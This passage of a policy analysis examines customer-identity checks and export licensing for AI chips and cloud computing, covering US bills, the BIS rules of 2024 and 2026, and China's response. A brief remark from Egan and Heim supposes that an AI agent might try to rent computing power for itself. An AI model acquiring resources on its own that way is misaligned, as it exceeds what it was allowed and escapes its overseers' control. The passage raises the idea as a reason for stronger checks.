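1. Identify the customer by collecting a name, an address, contact details and a means of payment.
2. Verify those details against a passport, a company register or another independent source.
3. Find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer, sometimes through several other companies.
4. Record the place of use. For a chip, this is the building where it will run. For a cloud service, it is the place from which the customer logs in.
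5. Keep the records for long enough that investigators can use them.
6. Flag risky transactions, such as a very large order from a company with no known source of money.
7. Report those transactions to the government.

The later steps depend on the second. Comparing a customer's name with a sanctions list achieves nothing if the name is false.

### The minimum list in the 2024 Senate bill

The 2024 Senate bill left the details to its new office, which would have had a year to issue binding standards for chip sellers and cloud companies. Under the bill's text, the standards had to cover at least the following:

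- collecting the customer's name, internet address (where there is one), place of use and beneficial owners;
- protecting personal and commercially sensitive information;
- keeping the records;
- identifying and reporting potential customers or transactions that could pose national security risks.

The list does not include verification. The office could have added it, since these were only minimum requirements, but verification is too important to leave out of the statute. The bill also set no ownership percentage, retention period or deadline for reporting a suspicious customer, but an agency can reasonably settle those details.

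A more serious problem is that the standards applied only "when transacting with foreign persons". The bill treated any company organised under American law as a US person, whoever owned it. A foreign group could therefore have formed a company in Delaware, and the seller would have had no duty to ask who owned it. Ownership information is most useful for finding out whether an apparently American customer is foreign-owned, but the bill required sellers to collect it only from customers they already knew to be foreign.

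Chip sales raise a further difficulty because chip designers sell much of their output to server makers and distributors. A designer that checked a server maker in Taiwan would learn who owns it, but the server maker might not yet know which data centre would buy the finished machines. Each later seller would have to repeat the check, and that seller would often be a foreign company that an American regulator would struggle to supervise. BIS has partly addressed the problem for chip manufacturing. Its January 2025 rule on foundries introduced a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

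### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The most detailed American scheme for cloud companies is BIS's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). It was meant to carry out Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers and part of Biden's 2023 order on AI. Every American IaaS provider, including resellers, would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme.

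The provider would first have had to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the remaining duties would not have applied. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual with "substantial control" over the customer or a stake of at least 25 per cent. A Delaware company with a large foreign shareholder would therefore have faced the checks that the Senate bill would have let it skip.

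Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, country of incorporation, owners, email address, telephone number and payment details, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet, and record where the customer would use the service. It would also have had to log the IP address and time of each later access. It could have verified identity with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its identity-checking programme would have had to specify when it would refuse an account, restrict it during checks or close it. The provider would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

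Each year the provider would have certified its programme to the department and listed the foreign accounts it could not verify, with a date for closing each one if verification kept failing. The department could inspect the programme and request an audit.

#### Foreign resellers

Hackers often rent American servers through foreign resellers that keep poor records. BIS could not easily supervise those resellers, so it made their American suppliers responsible for doing so. A provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a similar identification programme. If the department asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider had to supply it within ten days. If a reseller failed to correct known problems, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days.

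The proposal did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. Commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but the rule probably would not have covered one that rented out its own servers abroad.

#### Reports on the training of large models

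A provider would also have had to report within 15 days if it knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign person was using its service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the names of the customer and its ultimate owner, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. Foreign resellers would have reported to their American supplier, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

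BIS deferred the technical threshold for these models to later notices, so the proposal left unclear how many customers it would affect. Besides ordinary rentals, an American company would have to report an investment in a foreign start-up if it made the investment partly in computing credits and had reason to believe that the start-up would use them to train such a model.

#### Exemptions and special measures

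A provider could have avoided the identification duties by running an approved programme to detect and stop abuse of its servers. The department would have considered whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry group for sharing warning signs when deciding whether to approve the programme. This option suits hacking better than AI training, because hackers can often be identified more easily from their behaviour than from their paperwork, while a foreign military laboratory training a model may look just like any other customer. Exempt providers would still have had to report training by foreign persons, but they would not have collected the owners' names when the account opened and would have had to find them out later.

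The department could also have imposed "special measures" that banned or restricted accounts for a particular foreign person or for customers in a country that was a major source of abuse. A measure would have lasted up to a year unless the department extended it. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, a long time given that BIS justified the rule partly by how quickly hackers switch to new servers.

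### The proposal's legal status in late 2026

In 2024, Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* said a final rule was likely within months. None appears to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as proposed, in an entry based on a copy from March 2025.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training. Trump's own 2021 order remains. It rests on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in Executive Order 13694. Trump amended Obama's order in June 2025 but did not end it, according to Crowell's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025). The Commerce Department could therefore still require identity checks and impose special measures. It could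 probably also keep some duties concerning resellers, because the 2021 order mentions people who sublease a service.

BIS has since approached the problem through export licences. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency's November 2026 rule on remote access applies to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. An operator therefore has to identify its customer's parent to know whether it needs a licence. This check is narrower than the one in the 2024 proposal, because it could miss a controlling shareholder in Beijing if the customer had its headquarters in London and no corporate parent.

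### A scheme limited to the largest customers

Egan and Heim would check far fewer customers but much more thoroughly. Their scheme would apply once a customer's total computing use reached roughly the amount needed to train a leading model of 2023, such as GPT-4. Cloud companies could calculate this total from their billing records alone. They suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

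The customer would provide proof of incorporation, lists of directors and senior managers, and the purpose of the work. For each beneficial owner, the provider would collect a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check the answers against public registers and watch for changes, such as signs that a customer that had ordered chips to run a model was training one instead. The provider would report customers that matched a government list of risk factors, including unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

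Egan and Heim add in a footnote that providers should confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account, because an AI system might one day try to rent computing power for itself. That was speculative in 2023 but is less so now that companies run AI agents in large numbers, and an agent with a payment card can already complete many online sign-up forms.

The scheme has two advantages over the Senate bill. It could include American customers, so it would also serve the aim of preventing catastrophe, and it would ignore the vast majority of cloud users. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it.

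That expectation is now doubtful. Running finished models for users takes far more computing than it did in 2023, and a popular chatbot company could exceed a limit on total use without training anything. Even among developers, Egan and Heim estimate that experiments and failed attempts may bring a project's total computing to two to four times that of the final training run. A regulator would have to raise the threshold or accept a longer list. A longer list would be tolerable, since the checks cost little for a customer of this size.

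They also suggest combining this with Trump's 2021 order, so that all cloud customers get light checks and those above the threshold get a full investigation. This is the best of the designs so far, provided the light checks are simple enough for a small web host to carry out.

### How the checks would apply to one customer

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented company formed in Singapore three months ago, wants to rent 5,000 H100 chips in Texas for 180 days. It orders them through a reseller in Dubai, which has an account with the American cloud company that owns the chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $43 million. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, which is less than a third of the American threshold for a frontier model but more than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4.

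| Check | What it could reveal about Larkfield | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A new company whose address belongs to a firm that sets up companies | Whether it has a real business |
| Verification | A genuine registration and a director with a valid passport | Whether the director makes the decisions |
| Beneficial owners | A founder with 30 per cent, and a holding company in another country with 70 | Who owns the holding company, if that country keeps its register secret |
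| Place of use | An office in Singapore, but logins mostly from elsewhere | Who is at the keyboard, since an internet address identifies a connection |
| Payment | Money from a company that is not among the declared owners | Why that company is paying |
| Records | The same payer behind an account that another provider closed | Nothing at all, unless someone compares the two files |

Together, these facts are a good reason for the reseller to hold the order until Larkfield explains who owns the holding company and why a third party is paying. If Larkfield refuses, the reseller cannot claim a reasonable belief that it knows its customer. None of the facts proves wrongdoing, because all start-ups are new, they often use an agent's address, and investors sometimes pay their bills directly.

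Under the Senate bill, the American cloud company would have checked its own customer, the reseller in Dubai. It would have asked where the service would be used, and the reseller might have mentioned Singapore, but the bill would not have expressly required the company to make the reseller investigate Larkfield. The reseller would also have counted as a cloud provider, but American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so.

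The 2024 proposal would have done better, since the reseller would have had to carry out the checks to keep its American supplier. The file on Larkfield would still have stayed in Dubai. The department would have had a right to see the reseller's written procedures, but it could have requested details about a particular customer only after receiving a report about AI training. An investigator with other suspicions would have needed help from the reseller or the local authorities.

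If Larkfield had instead been formed in Delaware and rented directly from the cloud company, the Senate bill would not have required a check. The 2024 proposal would still have applied if a foreign individual owned or controlled enough of the holding company.

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply in either case if its threshold were 2 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield would reach half of that after 58 days, 80 per cent after 94 and the full amount after 117. The cloud company would not have to wait for those warnings, because a customer ordering 5,000 chips for six months would negotiate a contract first.

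### Objections and the experience of banks

BIS received 21 comments when it first asked about identity checks in 2021, before it added the duties on AI. Many commenters supported the checks in principle. The main objections concerned cost, privacy, the loss of foreign customers and how easily a determined customer could evade the checks.

#### Cost

BIS estimated in 2024 that its rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which BIS thought the rule would not affect. That averages about $11,000 per company in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

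BIS's estimate of the government's own costs looks too low. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200. Those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, more than 200 times BIS's highest figure. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and it covers much more than opening accounts. Banks also monitor huge numbers of small payments, while a cloud company has few customers that rent thousands of chips.

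The burden depends mostly on the size of the customer. BIS expected identification and record-keeping to take 20 minutes on average. At an assumed labour cost of $100 an hour, that is about $33, which is more than six months' revenue from a customer renting a $5-a-month web server. A 100-hour investigation of Larkfield would cost $10,000, or about 0.02 per cent of its rent. The objection is therefore strong against the broad 2024 proposal but weak against a scheme for large customers.

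#### Privacy

Identity files contain home addresses, payment details and login times, so a stolen file could help a spy identify the people behind a sensitive project. Some commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. BIS responded by requiring providers to protect the files and limit staff access, and it dropped national identity numbers because checking them would be burdensome and unnecessary.

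Egan and Heim's scheme would collect those numbers, but only from the owners of very large customers, whose banks usually have them already. This seems fair in return for access to tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Requiring the same from someone who runs a political blog on a rented server would be much harder to justify. A provider's ability to see a customer's actual work raises a separate privacy problem, which matters more when a regulator wants to verify how much computing a developer used.

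#### Loss of customers to foreign clouds

Some commenters warned that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. Egan and Heim also worry about the United States acting alone, and concede that strict American rules could push customers towards countries with weaker ones. In 2023 they counted on the dominance of American cloud companies to limit the damage while other governments adopted similar checks.

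In banking, this kind of cooperation relies on international organisations that have no equivalent in cloud computing. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set common standards against money laundering. It publishes a list of countries with seriously inadequate safeguards, and its members apply extra checks to customers from those countries. A separate network connects 166 national financial intelligence units, the agencies that analyse reports from banks.

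Foreign clouds still depend heavily on American chips, which gives the United States some influence over them through export licences. The November 2026 rule uses that influence, and its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A Chinese laboratory therefore gains less than it once did by leaving an American cloud for a Malaysian one. A European bank or hospital can still switch to avoid paperwork, but a high threshold would exempt most such customers anyway.

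#### Hidden owners and split orders

Several commenters thought identity checks would fail because capable hackers know how to pass them. Experience in banking gives this objection considerable support. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has long struggled with shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide their owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would help. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from the register, which removed most of its value for checking a Delaware company.

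People also adapt to published thresholds. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A customer could similarly spread a large computing project over several accounts or providers, although splitting a large training run would make it less efficient. Egan and Heim want providers to compare information to detect such splitting, and suggest cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two companies have in common. Providers would first need assurance that this cooperation doesn't break antitrust law.

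Even an honest attempt to find a company's owners can fail. If five people each own a fifth of it, none reaches the 25 per cent threshold. The test of "substantial control" might identify the person in charge, but it requires judgement, and a salesperson with a $43 million contract pending has reason not to investigate closely. A better rule would require large customers to disclose every significant owner and the source of their money, and require the provider to refuse the order if it could not verify the answers.

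Checks also work only if the companies carrying them out expect penalties for failure. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, along with more evasion by customers. Large failures still happen. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In 2026 the authorities proposed changes to banks' anti-money-laundering programmes and a scheme to reward whistleblowers, according to Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026).

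This history suggests that a form nobody checks will probably achieve little. More reports do not necessarily mean less crime, and the spending figures do not show how much money laundering the banks prevented. The records can still help investigators trace a transaction and seize the money years later. That benefit is smaller for AI, because a customer that has finished training a model can copy the weights and leave, so customers placing large orders have to be checked before they get access.

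Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators spot-check customers themselves, without relying on the cloud company's file. This is feasible because there are few large orders. A team of a few dozen people could examine most new companies that try to rent 5,000 chips, whereas a bank regulator could never examine every account holder.

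## Licensing chip exports and remote access

Under export licensing, the government decides whether a sale can go ahead, rather than leaving the decision to the seller after customer checks. It can refuse a licence even when the customer's documents are in order. The United States has required licences for selling advanced chips to China since 2022, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips in another country without a licence.

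### How an export licence works

Most goods leave the United States without a licence. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the product's export control code, destination, recipient and intended use. An exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stating the product, quantity, recipient and purpose. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application. BIS may approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

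Officials follow a published review policy for each kind of application. Under a "presumption of denial", they will almost certainly refuse a licence unless the applicant has an exceptional reason. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh the risks of each transaction without presuming denial. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the licence requirement.

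The controls also apply after a chip leaves the United States. They cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers", which are changes of user or use within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, they extend to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Otherwise a foundry in Taiwan could ship advanced chips directly to a server maker in Malaysia without involving BIS.

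### Why renting chips escaped the controls

These rules all concern what happens to a product, but a cloud company sells a service and keeps the product. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software on American servers, which foreigners could use remotely as long as the company did not let them download it or give them any code, licence key or controlled technology.

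This position was reasonable in 2009, when cloud customers mostly rented ordinary processors that they could also have bought. It became a serious gap once BIS restricted the chips themselves. A company in Shanghai needed a licence to import 1,000 H100s, and its Malaysian subsidiary needed one to buy them, because the requirement also applied to companies with a Chinese parent. But either could legally rent remote access to 1,000 H100s from an unrelated Malaysian company. Such rentals were possible in countries including Thailand and Malaysia, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

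In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence service or a weapons programme. Few customers would disclose such a purpose, so the warning did not affect most commercial rentals.

### Three changes of policy on chip sales

The October 2022 controls required a licence to send advanced chips to China. A year later BIS extended the requirement to dozens of other countries and to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Sales to most of the world still needed no licence.

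In the Biden administration's last week, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions for favoured buyers. Companies in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could have bought chips fairly freely. Most other countries would each have had a separate fixed allowance of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, with additional routes for approved companies. Arms-embargoed countries would have remained under the strictest controls.

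Data centre owners could have applied for advance approval as "validated end users". According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies based in the United States or an allied country could have received one approval for sites around the world, subject to limits on where they put their computing power. Other companies could have sought approval for one country at a time. Small orders would not have needed a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million in total processing performance (TPP) per recipient per year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s.

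The rule would have limited how many chips a country could accumulate, even if BIS never discovered who was using them, so it would have depended less on customers' honesty than a rule about Chinese ownership. But it also grouped Poland and Switzerland with countries that had much weaker ties to the United States, and it would have required American companies to ration sales to customers who were not suspected of wrongdoing. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters then spent a year and a half unsure which parts of the rule still reflected official policy, because some parts restated older guidance.

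In January 2026 the administration loosened its chip export policy on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing license applications for some chips for buyers in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800, meets both limits, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 meets neither. Exporters must also meet other conditions, including that the chips are independently tested in the United States and that sales to China don't exceed half the volume of the same product sold to American customers.

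The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2023 limits. BIS justified the change as securing the benefits of American leadership in AI. A Chinese company could now hope to buy the H200, which it would previously have had to rent abroad, but it could only rent the newest chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which applies while the public comments on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 2018 export control act lets BIS skip the usual notice and comment.

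The rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place. BIS does not treat a login from Shanghai as an export of the chip. It regulates the use of chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad, and requires a licence when they are used to supply certain foreign customers. The requirement covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

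#### What the supplier knows

A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives covered customers a significant volume of computing power. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a supplier's deliberate failure to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

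Even so, the test depends on what the supplier could find out. If a customer uses convincing documents to hide its Chinese parent company, an honest supplier may ship the chips without breaking this requirement. If evidence of this emerges later, the data centre may still have to apply for a licence.

A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, though few of the others rent many AI chips. Indirect access is also covered, so a Japanese data centre that leases servers to a reseller in Dubai may need a licence if it knows the reseller's customer is a laboratory in Beijing.

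#### The volume and the linked sites

Access becomes significant above 12 million aggregate TPP. The word "aggregate" suggests that an operator must add up the TPP of the chips serving all its covered customers. Otherwise, ten Chinese companies could each rent just under the limit from the same building.

The operator also has to count together data centres whose networks let them work as one, so it cannot stay under the threshold by dividing 2,000 chips among three nearby buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, so that they know how much they supply. The firm also expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be among the main subjects of industry comments.

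#### Later changes of use

The control also applies to chips that left the United States for a permitted purpose. Suppose a data centre in Japan bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Japanese car makers. If it now rents 1,000 of them to a company whose parent is based in Beijing, it needs an American licence, even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies even if the current owner bought the chips second-hand and had no part in exporting them.

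Foreign assembly does not remove the obligation. American export rules often exempt foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. According to Morrison Foerster, this rule has no such minimum, so it still covers a server in which a foreign company has combined American chips with expensive equipment of its own.

#### Existing services

A data centre that already provided a significant volume to covered customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious because an operator that loses access to new Nvidia chips will have trouble keeping its other customers.

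BIS's legal position is less clear for chips that an operator bought before the rule existed and has continued to use in the same way, because no export or change of use takes place after the rule's publication. This may be why the provision puts the operator's future purchases at risk, rather than relying only on fines for the existing service. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

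#### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators need no licence for commercial recommender systems, the software that selects products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption protects a large, ordinary business, but the same chips can also train a language model. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, for example, develops both recommender systems and chatbots. A cloud company that cannot inspect its customer's code would have to rely on the customer's description and on technical signs of how the customer is using the chips. A workable licence condition might require the customer to keep the two kinds of work on separate machines.

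### Why the limit is so low

The TPP of an H100 is about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would perform:

760 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

They would therefore need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold for a frontier model:

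10^26 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.5 years

The new limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to only about 330 Nvidia B200 chips. The 2024 Senate bill would have required data centres to register only above about 1.6 billion TPP, measured at 16 bits, which is more than 130 times the new limit. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders had a limit more than twice as high as the new one.

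The limit could be far higher if it were meant only to stop Chinese companies from training the very largest models abroad, but a much smaller cluster can train a useful model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so 760 of those chips would have finished in about five months. Fine-tuning an existing model, or distilling one from a stronger model's answers, may take even less computing.

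The limit also affects companies that run finished models. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, about as many as V3, needs roughly 74 billion operations to generate each token. At a tenth of their peak speed, 760 H100s could generate about a million tokens per second, enough to run many AI agents at once. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, and a threshold designed only for long training runs would not cover running them.

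A low limit also makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting an order. To rent 20,000 H100s without a licence, a laboratory would need at least 27 unlinked data centres, each supplying no more than about 740 chips to covered customers. Training one model across that many sites would be slow and conspicuous. Running a finished model would be easier to split because the sites hardly need to communicate, and each operator would know only about its own share. BIS would have to compare the operators' customer records to find the total, because the licence requirement alone does not create a central register of rentals below the limit.

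The low threshold will catch some customers of little regulatory interest. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, which a Chinese car maker training driver-assistance software or a bank analysing documents could afford. BIS can approve such customers case by case, but its staff must examine every application. A simplified licence for modest, well-documented commercial uses would leave them more time for large AI laboratories.

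### The five added countries

The second main part of the rule restricts exports by destination, regardless of who will use the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

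This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exporter has to report such transactions monthly. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor would need one for the same chips. The exclusion concerns only the destination, so an American cloud company in Singapore that rented more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers would still need a licence for that use.

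The table assumes no other restriction applies, such as a sanction on a particular customer. The "before" column follows the usual reading of BIS's earlier opinions.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys 1,000 H200s for use in China | Licence, with case-by-case review from January 2026 | The same |
| A Japanese company buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence |
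| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s for Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence |
| An American company sends 1,000 H100s to its Malaysian data centre for Malaysian customers | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |
| An American company rents 1,000 H100s in Texas to a Chinese company | No licence | Apparently still no licence |

The last row shows a considerable gap. The new control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in Texas. If BIS's 2024 proposal on cloud customers had taken effect, it would at least have required the American company to identify its Chinese customer.

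Congress could close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control under the 2018 act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. This would cover foreign users of chips located in the United States and give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating remote use abroad. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The current bill will lapse too unless the Senate passes it by 3 January 2027.

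Treating American data centres more leniently is defensible because US authorities have more power over them. The FBI can serve a warrant on a company in Texas, and the government can order it to cut off a customer under sanctions. Chinese customers who can no longer rent in Malaysia may also move to American providers, which would bring them within reach of these powers. But BIS justified the rule by the danger of what Chinese laboratories could train, and a model's capability does not depend on where it is trained.

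### The dispute over the rule

BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of the controls on sales, and says advanced models could support weapons programmes, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the rule closed loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

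There is a strong case for treating remote access to chips consistently with exports. If a laboratory can train the same model on rented chips, a ban on buying them mainly changes who owns the hardware. The ban may even help the laboratory, which avoids paying for a data centre and can move to newer chips as soon as a cloud provider installs them.

However, renting leaves the American government with more control than selling does. An operator can disconnect a customer at short notice, whereas an H200 in a Shenzhen data centre is hard to recover. Operators also keep records of how much computing each customer uses. Approving sales of H200s in China while restricting rentals of the same chip in Japan could therefore shift computing to China, where the United States can monitor it least. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so it can avoid this result, but only if it makes supervised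 rentals easier to get approved than sales.

Under the rule, an application to sell the newest chips, such as the B200, to China faces a presumption of denial, while an application to rent them to a Chinese company from a foreign data centre gets case-by-case review. If BIS used that discretion to demand usage records, limits on training and a right to disconnect the customer, it could use licences to supervise how Chinese companies use the chips as well as to deny access. If it refused every application, Chinese companies would have more reason to buy Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

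Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week before the rule, had long argued more broadly that American controls cost American companies sales and gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Customers who cannot rent foreign chips would be a guaranteed market for that industry, making it easier to finance. How much this matters depends on whether Chinese factories can produce enough advanced chips to meet the additional demand.

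Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) also reports questions about the choice of countries, the government's ability to enforce the rule and the cost of compliance. Smugglers can change their route faster than BIS can amend a list, although the Commerce Secretary's power to add countries shortens the delay. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status in the export control system. These threats may persuade Malaysia to inspect more warehouses, but they may also make governments wary of building an AI industry on American hardware, especially when the rule favours American cloud companies over their own.

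Compliance will probably cost most where ownership is complicated. An operator has to trace the customer's ultimate parent, count the chips the customer uses across linked sites and watch for later changes. Large cloud companies already have the billing systems and lawyers for this, but a small Thai provider has neither and may refuse any customer whose company documents include a Chinese surname. BIS could reduce that risk by publishing examples of ownership structures that do not require a licence.

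BIS will also have to interpret a rule that it did not write. It described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, told Stan they had never seen this happen before. Outside drafters can overcome resistance in an agency that works closely with exporters, but they know less about how its licensing officers apply the regulations. That is another reason to take the public comments seriously, since nobody outside the government could comment before the rule took effect.

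### China's response

China objected the day after BIS issued the rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law against conduct abroad. The commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. It asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

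The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. A Japanese operator may now need US permission to serve a Chinese customer from Osaka, even if no American party is involved in the contract. The United States argues that it has jurisdiction because the chips contain its technology. Other governments have tolerated similar claims for years, partly because they cannot buy equivalent chips elsewhere, so this kind of control depends on the American lead it is meant to protect.

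BIS announced the rule while President Trump was on his way to China, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). He met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two were friendly but left the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The countries' trade truce is due to end in January, a few weeks before existing data centres need their licences. During the negotiations, BIS could soften the rule's effect without amending it by approving many applications.

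### China's draft controls on AI technology

China is also extending its export controls. On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

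Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This lets the ministry see what companies are exporting before it has to decide what to stop.

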